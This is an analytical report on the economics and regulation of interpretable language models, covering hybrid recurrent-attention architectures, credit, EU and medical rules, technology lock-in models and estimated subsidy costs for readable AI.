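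The researchers also fitted scaling formulas to smaller models. In the version with shared exponents, the part of the loss that more training text can remove is B/D^0.22, where D is the number of tokens and B is 94.9 for the transformer and 83.7 for the hybrid. If the rest of the loss is equal, the transformer needs about 1.8 times as much text to match the hybrid ((94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22) ≈ 1.8). The difference in B was statistically clear, but the hybrid's predicted overall advantage at 10^22 operations was not.

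Merrill and colleagues attribute the gain to the hybrid's ability to represent more kinds of calculation. Recurrent layers suit tasks in which each step changes the situation, such as tracking a ball under three cups as someone swaps them, while attention suits looking things up. Some problems in evaluating computer code need both, and the researchers prove that a hybrid can solve certain problems that neither kind of layer can solve alone. If language contains many such tasks, a model that can represent them directly may need fewer examples to learn them. This explanation of the gain is plausible, but the experiments don't establish it.

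After midtraining, a stage with more selective data, Olmo Hybrid outscored Olmo 3 in all five areas of Ai2's main benchmark suite. On RULER at 64,000 tokens, Olmo Hybrid scored 85.0% and Olmo 3 scored 70.9%. The hybrid scored 76.9% when it was prepared for long texts with the same method as Olmo 3, so more than half of its lead came from using a different method.

The advantage became much less consistent when Ai2 turned the base model into an assistant. It largely reused its Olmo 3 recipe, first training both models on long written reasoning, then on direct answers, and finally on pairs of better and worse answers:

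| Test | Olmo 3 after reasoning training | Hybrid after reasoning training | Olmo 3 after the final stage | Hybrid after the final stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (MMLU) | 74.9 | 80.5 | 69.1 | 73.6 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 94.4 | 93.8 | 79.6 | 72.9 |
| Competition maths (AIME 2024) | 69.6 | 66.2 | 23.5 | 10.1 |
| Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval) | 43.9 | 49.0 | 43.3 | 56.3 |

Ai2's best guess is that the hybrid needs different training examples. Most of the examples came from stronger models, and those that work well for training a transformer may not suit a hybrid. This would be a form of lock-in, because the training recipe had improved over several generations of transformers and the hybrid had no recipe of its own.

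### The saving that software used up

The hybrid should have saved the most in reinforcement learning, where a model generates many long attempts at each problem and learns from the results. A small memory footprint lets each GPU run more attempts at once.

But the hybrid's scores collapsed when Ai2 ran it with the open-source package vLLM. Small rounding errors probably built up as the model updated its summary with each token. Switching off some of vLLM's optimisations restored the scores but slowed the hybrid to between half and nine-tenths of the transformer's speed. Lambert concluded that reinforcement learning now took more compute for the hybrid than for Olmo 3.

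The paper's own projections are less pessimistic, because they count how many GPUs each model needs. For attempts of 32,000 tokens, they are:

| Model and settings | GPUs | Hours | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 96 | 769 | 73,800 |
| Olmo Hybrid, fast settings | 64 | 690 | 44,200 |
| Olmo Hybrid, safe settings | 64 | 920 | 58,900 |

On these figures, the software problem cut the saving from 40% to 20%. But Olmo 3 lacks a common technique that lets attention heads share keys and values, which would have shrunk its cache to a quarter. The remaining 20% saving might have disappeared in a comparison with a transformer that used this technique.

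These problems look temporary. Merrill and colleagues recovered similar scores with faster settings by storing the summary more precisely, and Lambert expected the open-source tools to take another three to six months to mature. Moonshot wrote prefix caching for its recurrent layers and contributed it to vLLM, nine months after MiniMax listed that as an open problem. Late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the team's GPU code optimisation. This supports the idea that AI-written code makes it easier to switch architectures, at least for a developer that already has a strong model.

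### A wager that hybrids made hard to settle

Computer scientists Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush have a bet on whether a "Transformer-like model" will still hold the best results on most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027. These terms come from the proposition quoted in Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a prediction market on the bet.

Resolving the Manifold question depends on people being able to tell what counts as transformer-like. One trader asked early on about hybrids such as Jamba. NVIDIA lists K3's architecture as a transformer, although about three-quarters of the layers that carry information between its tokens are recurrent. Manifold's traders put the chance at 64% in April 2026. Forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting site that has asked a nearly identical question since May 2024, put it at 98% in November 2025. Disagreement about definitions could explain part of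 that difference.

A stricter definition wouldn't settle the bet either, because the companies with the strongest models don't publish their architectures. Lambert put the odds that one of the three leading closed models used recurrent layers at about even, but called this "a total guess". Google's open Gemma 3 saves memory by restricting most of its attention layers to nearby text, but Google may build its closed models differently. If the leading companies have rejected recurrent layers, the spread of hybrids among open models is weaker evidence of what the best-funded developers want.

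### Could readable designs get in the same way?

Kimi K3 came 31 months after Mamba. Lock-in explains part of that time, since developers had to rewrite software and adapt training recipes that suited transformers. But early recurrent models were also worse at retrieval, and Mamba-2 fell behind as models grew, so researchers also needed time to improve the design. The companies that did this work didn't need subsidies, because they expected it to save them money.

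Hybrids found adopters by offering a training gain of perhaps 1.5 to 2 times and a KV cache up to three-quarters smaller, while keeping about a quarter of their attention layers. Even that didn't convince everyone, as IBM and MiniMax show. A rival to the transformer may therefore need an advantage of about this size, though the estimate of the training gain comes mainly from one matched pair of models.

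Readable language models fall short of that threshold. The larger ParityTransformer takes about 8 times a dense model's compute to train, so its efficiency would have to improve about twelvefold to match Olmo Hybrid's. If Merrill and colleagues are right, the hybrid became more efficient because its recurrent layers increased the range of calculations it could represent easily. That is discouraging for readable designs, most of which restrict what a model can do. EMO, the mixture of experts that groups its experts by subject, comes closest to a commercial advantage, because users can save memory by keeping only the relevant quarter of the experts. However, people still can't read how those experts compute.

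Combining a new design with the transformer is easier than replacing the transformer. Steerling-8B puts its concept module on top of an ordinary transformer, and the ParityTransformer keeps ordinary attention. A cautious developer could make a few layers readable, use them to monitor the model, and add more as the drawbacks shrank.

But a mixture helps less with readability than with memory. Each recurrent layer that replaces an attention layer reduces the cache immediately, and the remaining attention layers can make up for the recurrent layer's poor recall. If three of every four layers were readable, the fourth could still transform the information in ways nobody could follow. People could use the readable layers to look for known problems, but they couldn't rule out a hidden one while any opaque layers remained.

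## Can regulated sectors sustain interpretable models until they compete elsewhere?

If banks and hospitals had to use interpretable models, developers could sell to them for years while improving designs that nobody else would buy yet. Researchers who study innovation call such a market a protected niche. Whether regulated sectors are one depends on what their rules require, because buyers can keep using black-box models if the rules accept post-hoc explanations.

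### How a niche can change the main market

*Regime shifts to sustainability through processes of niche formation* (Kemp, Schot and Hoogma, 1998) examines how cleaner technologies could replace established ones in sectors such as transport and agriculture. Ideas for such technologies existed, but they took a long time to develop and demand for them was uncertain. The paper proposes strategic niche management, which means creating a protected space where people use the technology and developers learn from them, then phasing out the protection in a controlled way.

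A niche changes the main market only if developers learn from its users, costs fall, and the improvements work outside the niche. The gas turbine met these conditions. One that began operating at a Swiss power station in 1939 turned only about 17% of its fuel's energy into electricity. Air forces were willing to buy inefficient turbines because jets flew faster than propeller planes. Jet engineers developed alloys and cooling methods that let turbines run hotter and therefore more efficiently. Manufacturers used the same methods in power stations, and the best plants now convert more than 60%, partly by using waste heat to drive a steam turbine.

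Electric cars failed in a niche of this kind in the 1990s. California ruled in 1990 that 2% of the cars large manufacturers sold there in 1998 must have no exhaust emissions. General Motors built about 1,100 of its EV1 and leased them to drivers, but batteries stayed heavy and expensive. Manufacturers fought the rule, California weakened it, and General Motors took back the cars and destroyed most of them. Electric cars returned a few years later with lithium-ion batteries. Sales of phones and laptops, which no rule required, had paid for the improvements in those batteries.

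### What the rules accept

None of the main rules on credit, banking or medicine in the United States and the European Union requires an interpretable model:

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | How a black box can comply |
|---|---|---|
| US credit refusals | In force | The lender gives accurate main reasons |
| US bank guidance on model risk | Issued April 2026, not enforceable | The bank tests the model in whatever way suits it |
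| EU data protection law | In force | The company explains the decision, for example by showing what would have changed it |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Starts December 2027 or August 2028 | The developer gives users enough information to interpret the output |
| US exemption for clinical software | In force | The developer describes the basis for recommendations so that clinicians can review it |

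### Reasons for refusing credit

US credit law comes closest to creating a niche for interpretable models. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must give the specific main reasons, or tell the applicant how to get them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) applied this duty to black-box models. Lenders could not use a complex algorithm if it prevented them from giving accurate reasons, and not understanding their own model was no defence.

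But a footnote to the circular allowed post-hoc explanations if lenders could check their accuracy, which the bureau warned might be impossible for less interpretable models. In September 2023, the CFPB (2023) released a second circular about lenders that ticked reasons on the bureau's sample forms even when those weren't the real reasons.

The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. Lenders still have to give accurate reasons because the Act and its regulation did not change, but the withdrawal removed the bureau's clearest warning that a model might be too opaque to use.

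The CFPB's official commentary on the regulation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires a lender to give as reasons only factors that it actually scored, without leaving out a main one. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

Lenders may also choose how to pick the reasons. One accepted method compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who barely passed. Another compares them with the average for all applicants. Some invented numbers show that the two can disagree:

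| Factor | Applicant | Average, barely passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 35 | 15 | 50 | 30 |
| Debt compared with income | 15 | 38 | 23 | 40 | 25 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 12 | 2 | 15 | 5 |

The main reason is debt under the first method and payment history under the second. The commentary permits both, even though this lender's model is fully readable.

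These methods suit additive models, which give every factor its own points. A black box doesn't, so the lender needs a post-hoc method to estimate each factor's contribution. Suppose a black box approves people only if both their income and their savings are high enough, and an applicant falls short on both. Raising either one alone changes nothing, so varying one factor at a time would make it look as if neither mattered. A better method would attribute part of the denial to each factor, but the lender would then have to show that the split was accurate.

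The market's response to the 2022 circular shows that such a rule can easily create demand for explanation tools instead of interpretable models. Zest AI, which sells machine learning to lenders, welcomed the circular in its white paper *CFPB Circular 2022-03 Reminds Law-Abiding Lenders* as an opportunity to re-examine its methods for explaining its models.

Another legal reason to understand a credit model has weakened. Under the disparate-impact test, a lender could be liable for a policy that disproportionately excluded a protected group, even if the exclusion was unintentional. A lender can check any model for such effects by comparing rejection rates across groups, but it can find the responsible factor more easily in a readable model. The law firm Cooley reports in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* that the bureau removed this test from its regulation, effective 21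 July 2026. NCLC, a consumer-law organisation, reports that a pending lawsuit seeks to overturn the change.

### Bank supervision

US banks also have to manage the risk that their models are wrong. In April 2026, three regulators replaced the guidance on this that had been in place since 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) treats complexity as a source of risk, which slightly favours simple models. But it mentions "interpretability measures" only once, alongside comparisons with other models, as an option a bank might find more practical than examining a model's theory.

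The guidance is also voluntary. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they may still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. *Model Risk Management* (2026), the matching bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, also rescinds 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models.

The regulators excluded generative AI and AI agents from the new guidance because both are new and changing quickly, so the guidance does not encourage banks to adopt interpretable language models. The regulators said they would soon request information about banks' use of AI, but in July *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consulting firm CRA, still described that request as planned.

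### Europe's right to an explanation

The European Union's data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In February 2025 the Court of Justice explained what this means. In the case, a phone company had refused a customer in Austria a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal blog post, notes that her credit score was good.

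Under the ruling, as summarised in the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

This is a mixed result for interpretable models. A bank that published the full formula of a readable model would still owe its customer an explanation in plain language. A bank with a black box can rerun the model with different data and report how the result changes. That report is true of the model, unlike many post-hoc explanations, but it may be incomplete. The FICO credit data, for example, has 23 columns, which makes 253 pairs to vary, with several possible changes to each. A bank with an additive model can instead read the answer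 from the points the model assigns.

The court also limited secrecy, the other way a model can be a black box. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. This could reduce the commercial advantage of secret models, which Rudin identified as an obstacle to interpretable models, but it doesn't favour simple models over complicated ones.

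### The AI Act's moving dates

Under the EU's AI Act, many systems that assess people's creditworthiness or price life and health insurance are high-risk. Developers must make these systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it properly. This wording could favour interpretable models, but a developer could argue that good documentation and a post-hoc explanation tool are enough.

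Technical standards will probably settle much of that argument, because the law presumes that a system complies if it meets the official standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the European Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management.

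The delay led legislators to postpone the rules themselves. According to Cooley, the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, days before most high-risk duties were to start. These duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that other safety laws already cover. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that the EU mainly gained time.

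Because of the amendment, a company that had built an interpretable credit model to sell when the duties began would go another 16 months without the demand it expected. In the United States, the 2022 circular lasted less than three years. Protection that officials can postpone or withdraw this quickly is a poor basis for an investment that takes a decade to pay off. But the missing standards also give supporters of interpretable models an opportunity, because standards requiring that people be able to read the parts of a model that compute a credit decision could create a niche without any new law.

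### Medicine

US law gives developers of clinical software a reason to make it understandable. In 2016 Congress exempted some of this software from regulation as a medical device, on several conditions. One is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. A company with a readable scoring system could therefore avoid the time and expense of getting a device approved.

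The condition is weaker than it sounds. In its 2022 guidance on the exemption, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked developers to summarise their methods, data and validation studies, and it listed machine learning as a method they might use. A clinician can review such a summary without being able to follow the model. The exemption also excludes software that analyses medical images, a task for which hospitals use many of their neural networks.

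Software outside the exemption must be safe and effective for its intended use. The FDA has authorised more than 1,000 devices with AI, most of them for radiology, and many contain deep networks that nobody can interpret. A developer can satisfy the agency with evidence that the device works, much as drug companies can sell drugs whose mechanism is poorly understood.

### What regulated buyers use

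Insurance offers the best evidence that regulated buyers can sustain interpretable models for a long time. Insurers in many US states must file their pricing plans with regulators, and actuaries have used generalized linear models for decades. These are simpler relatives of the additive models that Rudin favours, and in their usual form each factor adjusts the price in a fixed way. Regulators, actuaries and software companies know how to work with them, which makes switching expensive.

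Banks and other financial firms seem more willing to add explanations to opaque models. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, while 34% said they understood it completely. Incomplete understanding therefore hasn't stopped regulated firms from using AI. Firms most often explained their AI with tools that estimate how much each factor mattered. The survey covered all uses of AI, so it doesn't show how many firms make credit decisions with a black box.

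Hospitals often use the predictive models offered by the company that supplies their records system. Nong and others reported in 2025 that about 65% of US hospitals used predictive models, and that 79% of those used models from that supplier. A few suppliers could therefore spread interpretable models quickly, but a doctor who wants one has little influence over which model her hospital buys.

This evidence concerns the use of models and doesn't show how much that use improved them. In the pneumonia case, doctors could find and correct the misleading asthma term, which is the kind of learning a niche should produce. The correction improved that model, but it improved the next one only to the extent that developers learned to look for similar errors.

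### Utah's alternative to a readable model

In October 2026, Utah showed that a regulator can let AI make medical decisions without requiring an interpretable model. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes a pilot in which Nolla Health's AI can prescribe only acne treatments from a short list of topical options. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after the AI issues them for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

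These safeguards limit what the AI can do and check what it has done, but none requires anyone to know how it reached a decision. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) gives the company relief from certain rules for 12 months. The state does not endorse the technology, and patients who suffer physical harm can still seek legal remedies.

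Such reviews are good at finding common mistakes and poor at finding rare ones. If reviewers recognise every serious error they see, their chance of seeing at least one is:

| Share of prescriptions with a serious error | First 100 reviews | First 500 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% |

That may be acceptable for acne creams, because the short list keeps most errors from doing much harm. A short list would be a weaker safeguard for a model that prescribed heart drugs, where one error in 1,000 could kill someone. People might find the cause of a rare error by reading the model, as they did with asthma. So legibility is most valuable where the stakes are high and errors are rare, but regulators can often avoid needing it by allowing AI to do only safer tasks first.

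Utah's approach also suits developers, because a company can use its best general model and limit it to a short list of permitted actions. A requirement to use an interpretable model would make the company change the model itself. If other regulators copy the pilot, the market for interpretable medical models could shrink before anyone has built good ones.

### Would success with tables carry over?

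Even a large niche for interpretable tabular models might do little for language models. Developing military jets helped power stations because both used hot turbine blades. But better code for fitting an EBM's curves would do nothing for a ParityTransformer or a weight-sparse transformer, because an EBM fits its curves to the columns of a table and text has no columns.

Skills would carry over better. A bank that employs people to read its credit model has staff who know what a suspicious factor looks like, and managers who expect an answer when they ask why a model did something. Regulators and courts could also learn to recognise a good explanation. These people would probably be among the first users of a competitive readable language model, but they can't supply the research needed to build one.

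Some regulated uses are technically closer to language models. Interpretable versions of tabular foundation models, such as TICL³, work with large transformers, so a bank that paid to make more of the transformer readable might help language models too. Medical imaging networks are another possibility, because they are small enough that a hospital supplier could consider designs that would be far too expensive for a leading language model. If developers learned to train a readable imaging network cheaply, some of their methods might carry over to language models. But FDA authorisation doesn't depend on readability, so the first customers would have to want readable networks for their own reasons.

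Credit law could in principle directly create demand for interpretable language models. A lender that let a language model decide on loans would have to give accurate reasons for each refusal. The model could list its reasons, but the list could omit what actually influenced the decision, and the lender would have trouble checking it. A model whose decision passed through named concepts could make the reasons easier to check, provided the concepts didn't carry information beyond what their names describe.

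The lender has a cheaper option, however. A language model can read an applicant's bank statements and fill in columns such as monthly income and missed payments, which an additive model then uses to make the decision. The lender can tell applicants which columns counted against them, so an applicant whose income the language model misread has a chance to notice. This arrangement secures a use for the interpretable tabular model but leaves the language model as opaque as before.

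There is no clear public evidence yet of a bank, insurer or hospital choosing a language model because it is interpretable by design. A regulated buyer that chose Steerling-8B would have to accept a model well behind its rivals, and no regulator has required an interpretable design. The US bank regulators' planned request for information is one of the few near-term chances to change this, since they have not yet decided what to expect of banks that use language models.

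## How large and how long a subsidy would tip research

Regulators have not created a market for interpretable language models, so anyone who wants research to change direction soon would have to fund the change. The cost depends on whether developers stay with dense models mainly because everyone else does, or because interpretable models will always need more compute.

### Why a leader keeps its lead

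Many technologies get better as more people use them, which economists call increasing returns. Users find faults, other companies write software for the technology, and workers learn to use it. Sometimes the number of users matters in itself. For example, *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article, notes that a railway gains more from a track gauge when more connecting railways use it.

The economist Brian Arthur modelled competition between two such technologies. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) showed that a market can lock in to one of them by chance, even if it is the worse one, and that ordinary taxes and subsidies can't easily reverse the result. Arthur had already worked out the mechanism in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983).

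In his model, two kinds of buyer arrive in random order and each picks whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment. With some invented values, the choice between dense and readable models could look like this:

| Buyer | Value of a dense model | Value of a readable model |
|---|---|---|
| Cares most about performance | 10 + number of earlier dense buyers | 4 + number of earlier readable buyers |
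| Cares most about legibility | 5 + number of earlier dense buyers | 8 + number of earlier readable buyers |

At first each buyer follows their own taste, so the lead moves back and forth at random. If dense models get four buyers ahead, they become the better choice even for buyers who want readable models (5 + 4 is more than 8), and everyone buys dense models from then on. Readable models would have to get seven buyers ahead to win over the performance buyers. If the two kinds of buyer are equally common, and buyers follow their own taste when the values tie, dense models have a 7/11 (64%) chance of winning.

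Suppose dense models lead by 100 buyers. A legibility buyer then values a dense model 97 units more than a readable one, so a subsidy of 90 units per buyer would change no one's choice. A subsidy of 107 would lead every buyer to choose the readable model, and each sale would reduce the subsidy the next buyer needs. Arthur says a government that tries to keep both technologies in use this way is on a "razor-edge", because small subsidies do nothing and large ones drive out the former leader.

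Waiting also raises the cost of the subsidy in this model. If all the later buyers care most about performance and the government pays each of them just enough to change their choice, overcoming a lead of 100 costs 5,778 units in total. Overcoming a lead of 200 costs 21,528, almost four times as much.

Arthur's result depends on returns continuing to grow with experience. If each technology's returns level off at their own value, the two can share the market permanently.

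### When researchers follow profit

In Arthur's model, technologies improve because people use them. In AI, a small number of research teams determine which architectures improve, so a model of researchers' choices fits better. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) provides such a model for clean and dirty energy. In the model, each scientist works on whichever technology promises more profit, and every discovery builds on earlier ones in the same technology.

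With r for readable and d for dense, their formula for the relative profit from research is

profit(r) / profit(d) = (η_r / η_d) × (p_r / p_d)^(1/(1−α)) × (L_r / L_d) × (A_r / A_d)

Here η is the chance that a research project succeeds, p is the price of what the technology produces, L is the number of workers who use it, A is its productivity, and α measures how much production depends on machines rather than workers. The lagging technology's output sells for more because it is scarce, but the leader has more users and a better base to build on.

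The direction of research depends on the elasticity of substitution, ε. If one product becomes 1% more expensive relative to the other, its relative sales fall by about ε%. When ε is above 1, the technology that is already ahead has the stronger advantages, so research goes to it.

The formula becomes much simpler if compute is the only cost, so that the readable product costs k times as much as the dense one. In equilibrium the price and productivity terms cancel, and the number of workers follows sales. Ignoring a small adjustment for progress within each period, this leaves

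profit(r) / profit(d) ≈ (η_r / η_d) × k^(1−ε)

If research on both is equally likely to succeed, a subsidy has to multiply the profit from readable research by at least k^(ε−1) to attract researchers:

| Penalty, k | ε = 1.5 | ε = 3 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 times | 4 times | 512 times |
| 3 | 1.7 times | 9 times | About 20,000 times |
| 10 | 3.2 times | 100 times | 1 billion times |

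Close substitutes let a change in research direction last without support, but they make the change much harder to start because hardly anyone buys the more expensive product.

A temporary subsidy tips research in this model if three conditions hold:

1. **ε > 1.** Buyers would accept a readable model in place of a dense one. This seems likely for chatbots and coding tools if the two are equally capable. It fails if people use small readable models to inspect large dense ones, because the two are then complements. Acemoglu and colleagues find that a temporary subsidy has no lasting effect on where researchers work when the technologies are complements.
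2. **(η_r / η_d) × k^(1−ε) > 1 when the subsidy ends.** If research on both is equally productive, k has to fall below 1, so nearly catching up isn't enough. If readable research succeeded 1.5 times as often and ε were 3, it would be enough for k to fall below about 1.22.
3. **A_r grows faster than A_d during the subsidy.** Otherwise the gap never closes, however long the payments last.

AI differs most from the model on the third condition. Acemoglu and colleagues assume a fixed number of scientists and a subsidy large enough to move them all, so the dirty technology stops improving while the clean one catches up. No plausible subsidy would move every AI researcher. Readable models that improved threefold a year would close a tenfold gap in about two years if dense models stopped improving, but would never close it if dense models improved at the same rate.

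Stopping the use of the old technology takes more than redirecting research. In the model, dirty production stops growing in the long run only if ε is at least 1/(1−α), which is 1.5 when α is one-third. If the two technologies are weaker substitutes than that, research could tip toward readable models while companies' use of opaque models kept growing every year.

Good evidence from energy supports the assumption that researchers follow profit. Acemoglu and colleagues cite work showing that air conditioners became more efficient after oil prices rose, and that energy prices affected the number of energy-saving patents. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous (2022), in *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics*, review later studies and find "ample evidence" that innovation responds to such incentives. But changing fields takes researchers time and effort. Nowzohour (2021), in *Can adjustment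 costs in research derail the transition to green growth?*, extends the same model to include an obstacle to scientists changing fields. A specialist in dense transformers would likewise need time to become productive with sparse ones, so a programme might have to pay for retraining before it got any results.

### Is the lock-in harmful?

Even if AI research is locked in, it may be locked in to the right technology. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, distinguish three situations that people often confuse:

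- History determined which technology won, but the winner is as good as the alternatives.
- The winner turned out to be worse, but nobody could have known that at the time.
- People knew of a better alternative, or know of one now, that would be worth the cost of switching, and they still don't choose it.

Only the last is a market failure, and they think it is rare because someone can usually profit by organising the switch to a better technology. They dispute the best-known example, the QWERTY keyboard, and argue that VHS was not an inferior video format. They also warn that if private parties can't fix a problem, it may be impossible for anyone to fix.

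The lead that dense models hold looks more like the first situation than the last. Nobody has a readable language model that would be cheaper or better if everyone switched to it, and the known penalties suggest the opposite. Investors can also fund readable designs, as some have done with Guide Labs. This is a serious objection to the claim that a subsidy would only correct a historical accident.

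Defenders of the lock-in idea reply that Liebowitz and Margolis misdescribe the history of keyboards and video recorders, but two other replies matter more for AI. The first is that buyers may test unfamiliar technologies too little. Liebowitz and Margolis discuss a model by Robin Cowan in which nobody knows which technology is better until people try both. Each buyer prefers the familiar one, although everyone would benefit if somebody tested the other. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that a central planner could in principle do better here. This supports paying for tests whose results every developer could use, such as comparing a large readable model with a matched ordinary one.

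The other reply is that the buyer of a readable model doesn't receive all of its benefits. If legibility lets people discover that a model is dangerous, it also protects people who never bought it. A market could settle on the best technology for its customers and still provide too little legibility for everyone else. This is a reason to subsidise readable models even without lock-in, but it doesn't imply the subsidy would be temporary.

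### Paying for frontier runs

The simplest subsidy would pay developers the extra cost of training readable models at full scale. A worked example needs several assumptions, none of which is a forecast:

- A readable model starts with a penalty of 10, in line with the estimate for the ParityTransformer.
- Dense models need three times less compute each year to reach the same ability.
- The gap closes at a steady rate over five years.
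- The funder pays for one frontier run a year, and the dense version of that run always costs $1 billion.

The dense line improves threefold a year, or 243-fold over five years. To catch up in that time from an initial penalty of 10, the readable line has to improve 2,430-fold, or about 4.75-fold a year. With an initial penalty of 100, it would have to improve about 7.5-fold a year.

The funder pays (k − 1) × $1 billion each year:

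| Year | Penalty, from 10 | Extra cost | Penalty, from 100 | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | $9.0 billion | 100 | $99.0 billion |
| 2 | 6.3 | $5.3 billion | 39.8 | $38.8 billion |
| 3 | 4.0 | $3.0 billion | 15.8 | $14.8 billion |
| 4 | 2.5 | $1.5 billion | 6.3 | $5.3 billion |
| 5 | 1.6 | $0.6 billion | 2.5 | $1.5 billion |
| **Total** | | **About $19 billion** | | **About $159 billion** |

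The size of the starting gap matters more than the length of the programme. If closing the tenfold gap took ten years, the total would rise to about $34 billion, while closing a threefold gap in five years would cost about $5 billion. These figures cover only one developer's training costs. Four developers would cost four times as much, and a readable model that was also slower to run would need further support.

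Almost half of the $19 billion goes on the first run, when the readable design is at its worst. That is a strong reason not to begin with frontier models.

### When part of the penalty stays

The example also assumes that research can remove the whole penalty. If legibility rules out some efficient ways of computing, part of the penalty will remain. Suppose it falls steadily from 10 to 2 over five years and then stops falling. The funder spends about $24 billion in those years, and afterwards each readable run still costs $1 billion more than a dense one.

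The funder then has to keep paying. If the payments stopped, a developer could halve the cost of its next model by making it dense, so the subsidy would not have tipped research. An endowment earning 5% a year would need about $20 billion to cover one run a year forever, and more if frontier runs became more expensive.

A permanent subsidy can be affordable. A lasting penalty of 10% would add $100 million to the cost of a billion-dollar training run, and a government might consider that a reasonable price for being able to inspect the most powerful models. But it should evaluate the subsidy as a permanent expense, like aircraft inspection, rather than promise the cost will disappear.

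The evidence doesn't yet settle how much of the penalty would remain, though Gao and colleagues expect weight-sparse models to keep some of theirs.

### Three changes to the example

A funder could pay for small experiments instead of frontier runs. Each year it could fund 20 matched pairs of models, one readable and one dense, with each dense model costing $1 million. If the readable models cost 10 times as much at first and this penalty fell as before, five years of pairs would cost about $590 million. Employing 200 researchers at an assumed $500,000 each a year would add $500 million. Covering the extra cost of one readable frontier run in the fifth year, when the penalty would be 1.6, would bring the total to about $1.7 billion, less than a tenth of the original programme's cost.

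This works only if the small results carry over to large models. Mamba-2 kept up with transformers in small tests but fell behind at a billion parameters, so some of the pairs should be much larger than the rest.

The readable line catches up more slowly if its discoveries also help dense models. In the example, it gains 1.58-fold a year on the dense line. If half of that gain, measured in orders of magnitude, carries over to dense models, the gap shrinks by only 1.26-fold a year and takes ten years to close. If all of it carries over, the gap never closes.

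Readable models also benefit from work on dense ones. Better data, chips and training methods developed for dense models probably provide most of the first threefold gain in readable models at no extra cost. Acemoglu and colleagues report that their results can still hold when technologies borrow somewhat from each other, provided the clean technology can eventually advance mainly on its own. Advances in dense models are easier to use in a readable design that is close to the ordinary transformer, but that design's own improvements are also easier to copy into dense models.

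If enough buyers would pay twice as much for a readable model, the funder only has to cover penalties above 2. The five-year total falls from $19 billion to about $15 billion, and the payments end a year earlier. The effect is larger if the penalty stops falling at 2, because those buyers could then support readable models indefinitely without a subsidy. But readable models would be a niche, since everyone unwilling to pay double would still choose dense models.

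### Choosing an instrument

Funders have several ways to pay for a technology that the market doesn't yet want:

| Instrument | What triggers payment | Main weakness for readable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | A promising proposal | Developers may ignore the results |
| Prize | The first success at a stated goal | Teams need money before they win |
| Advance market commitment | Sales of a product that meets a stated standard | Someone has to write the standard in advance |
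| Procurement | Delivery of a model the buyer will use | The buyer may have to accept a weaker model |
| Mandate | Nothing, because companies bear the cost | Companies can lobby for delays and exemptions |

Grants suit the present stage because nobody knows which interpretable design will improve fastest. They also pay for work that no customer would buy, such as measuring interpretability or training matched dense models for comparison.

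An advance market commitment suits a product that is nearly ready. In 2009 donors committed $1.5 billion to top up the price of pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Manufacturers were already close to having suitable vaccines, and the promise gave them a reason to supply those countries. A similar commitment for AI could promise paid contracts for any readable model that needed no more than 1.2 times the compute of a dense model. It would cost almost nothing if nobody succeeded, but it wouldn't make developers attempt something they consider impossible.

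Government procurement has transformed a technology before. In the early 1960s, the US government bought nearly all American integrated circuits, for missiles and spacecraft, and their average price fell from about $50 in 1962 to less than $3 in 1968. Those buyers wanted small, light circuits and had no better alternative, whereas an agency buying a readable model today could usually get a much more capable dense model instead.

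All of these instruments except grants need a test of legibility that developers can't cheat. A prize for the share of output that passes through concepts, for example, would reward a developer for adding thousands of concepts that nobody understands. It might be better to have independent auditors look for faults deliberately planted in the model, and to score the model on how many they find by reading it. Designing that test could be the cheapest useful first step for a funder.

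Reimbursing extra costs also discourages developers from reducing their penalty, because they receive less money when they do. The funder could avoid this by announcing a fixed schedule of payments, with $9 billion in the first year, $5.3 billion in the second and so on, and letting companies keep whatever they save by improving faster.

### What funders spend now

Companies rarely publish what they spend on interpretability, so no reliable total exists. The public amounts are small compared with the cost of frontier runs:

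- Goodfire, which studies the insides of ordinary models, raised $50 million in 2025 and $150 million in early 2026.
- Guide Labs raised about $9 million in 2024.
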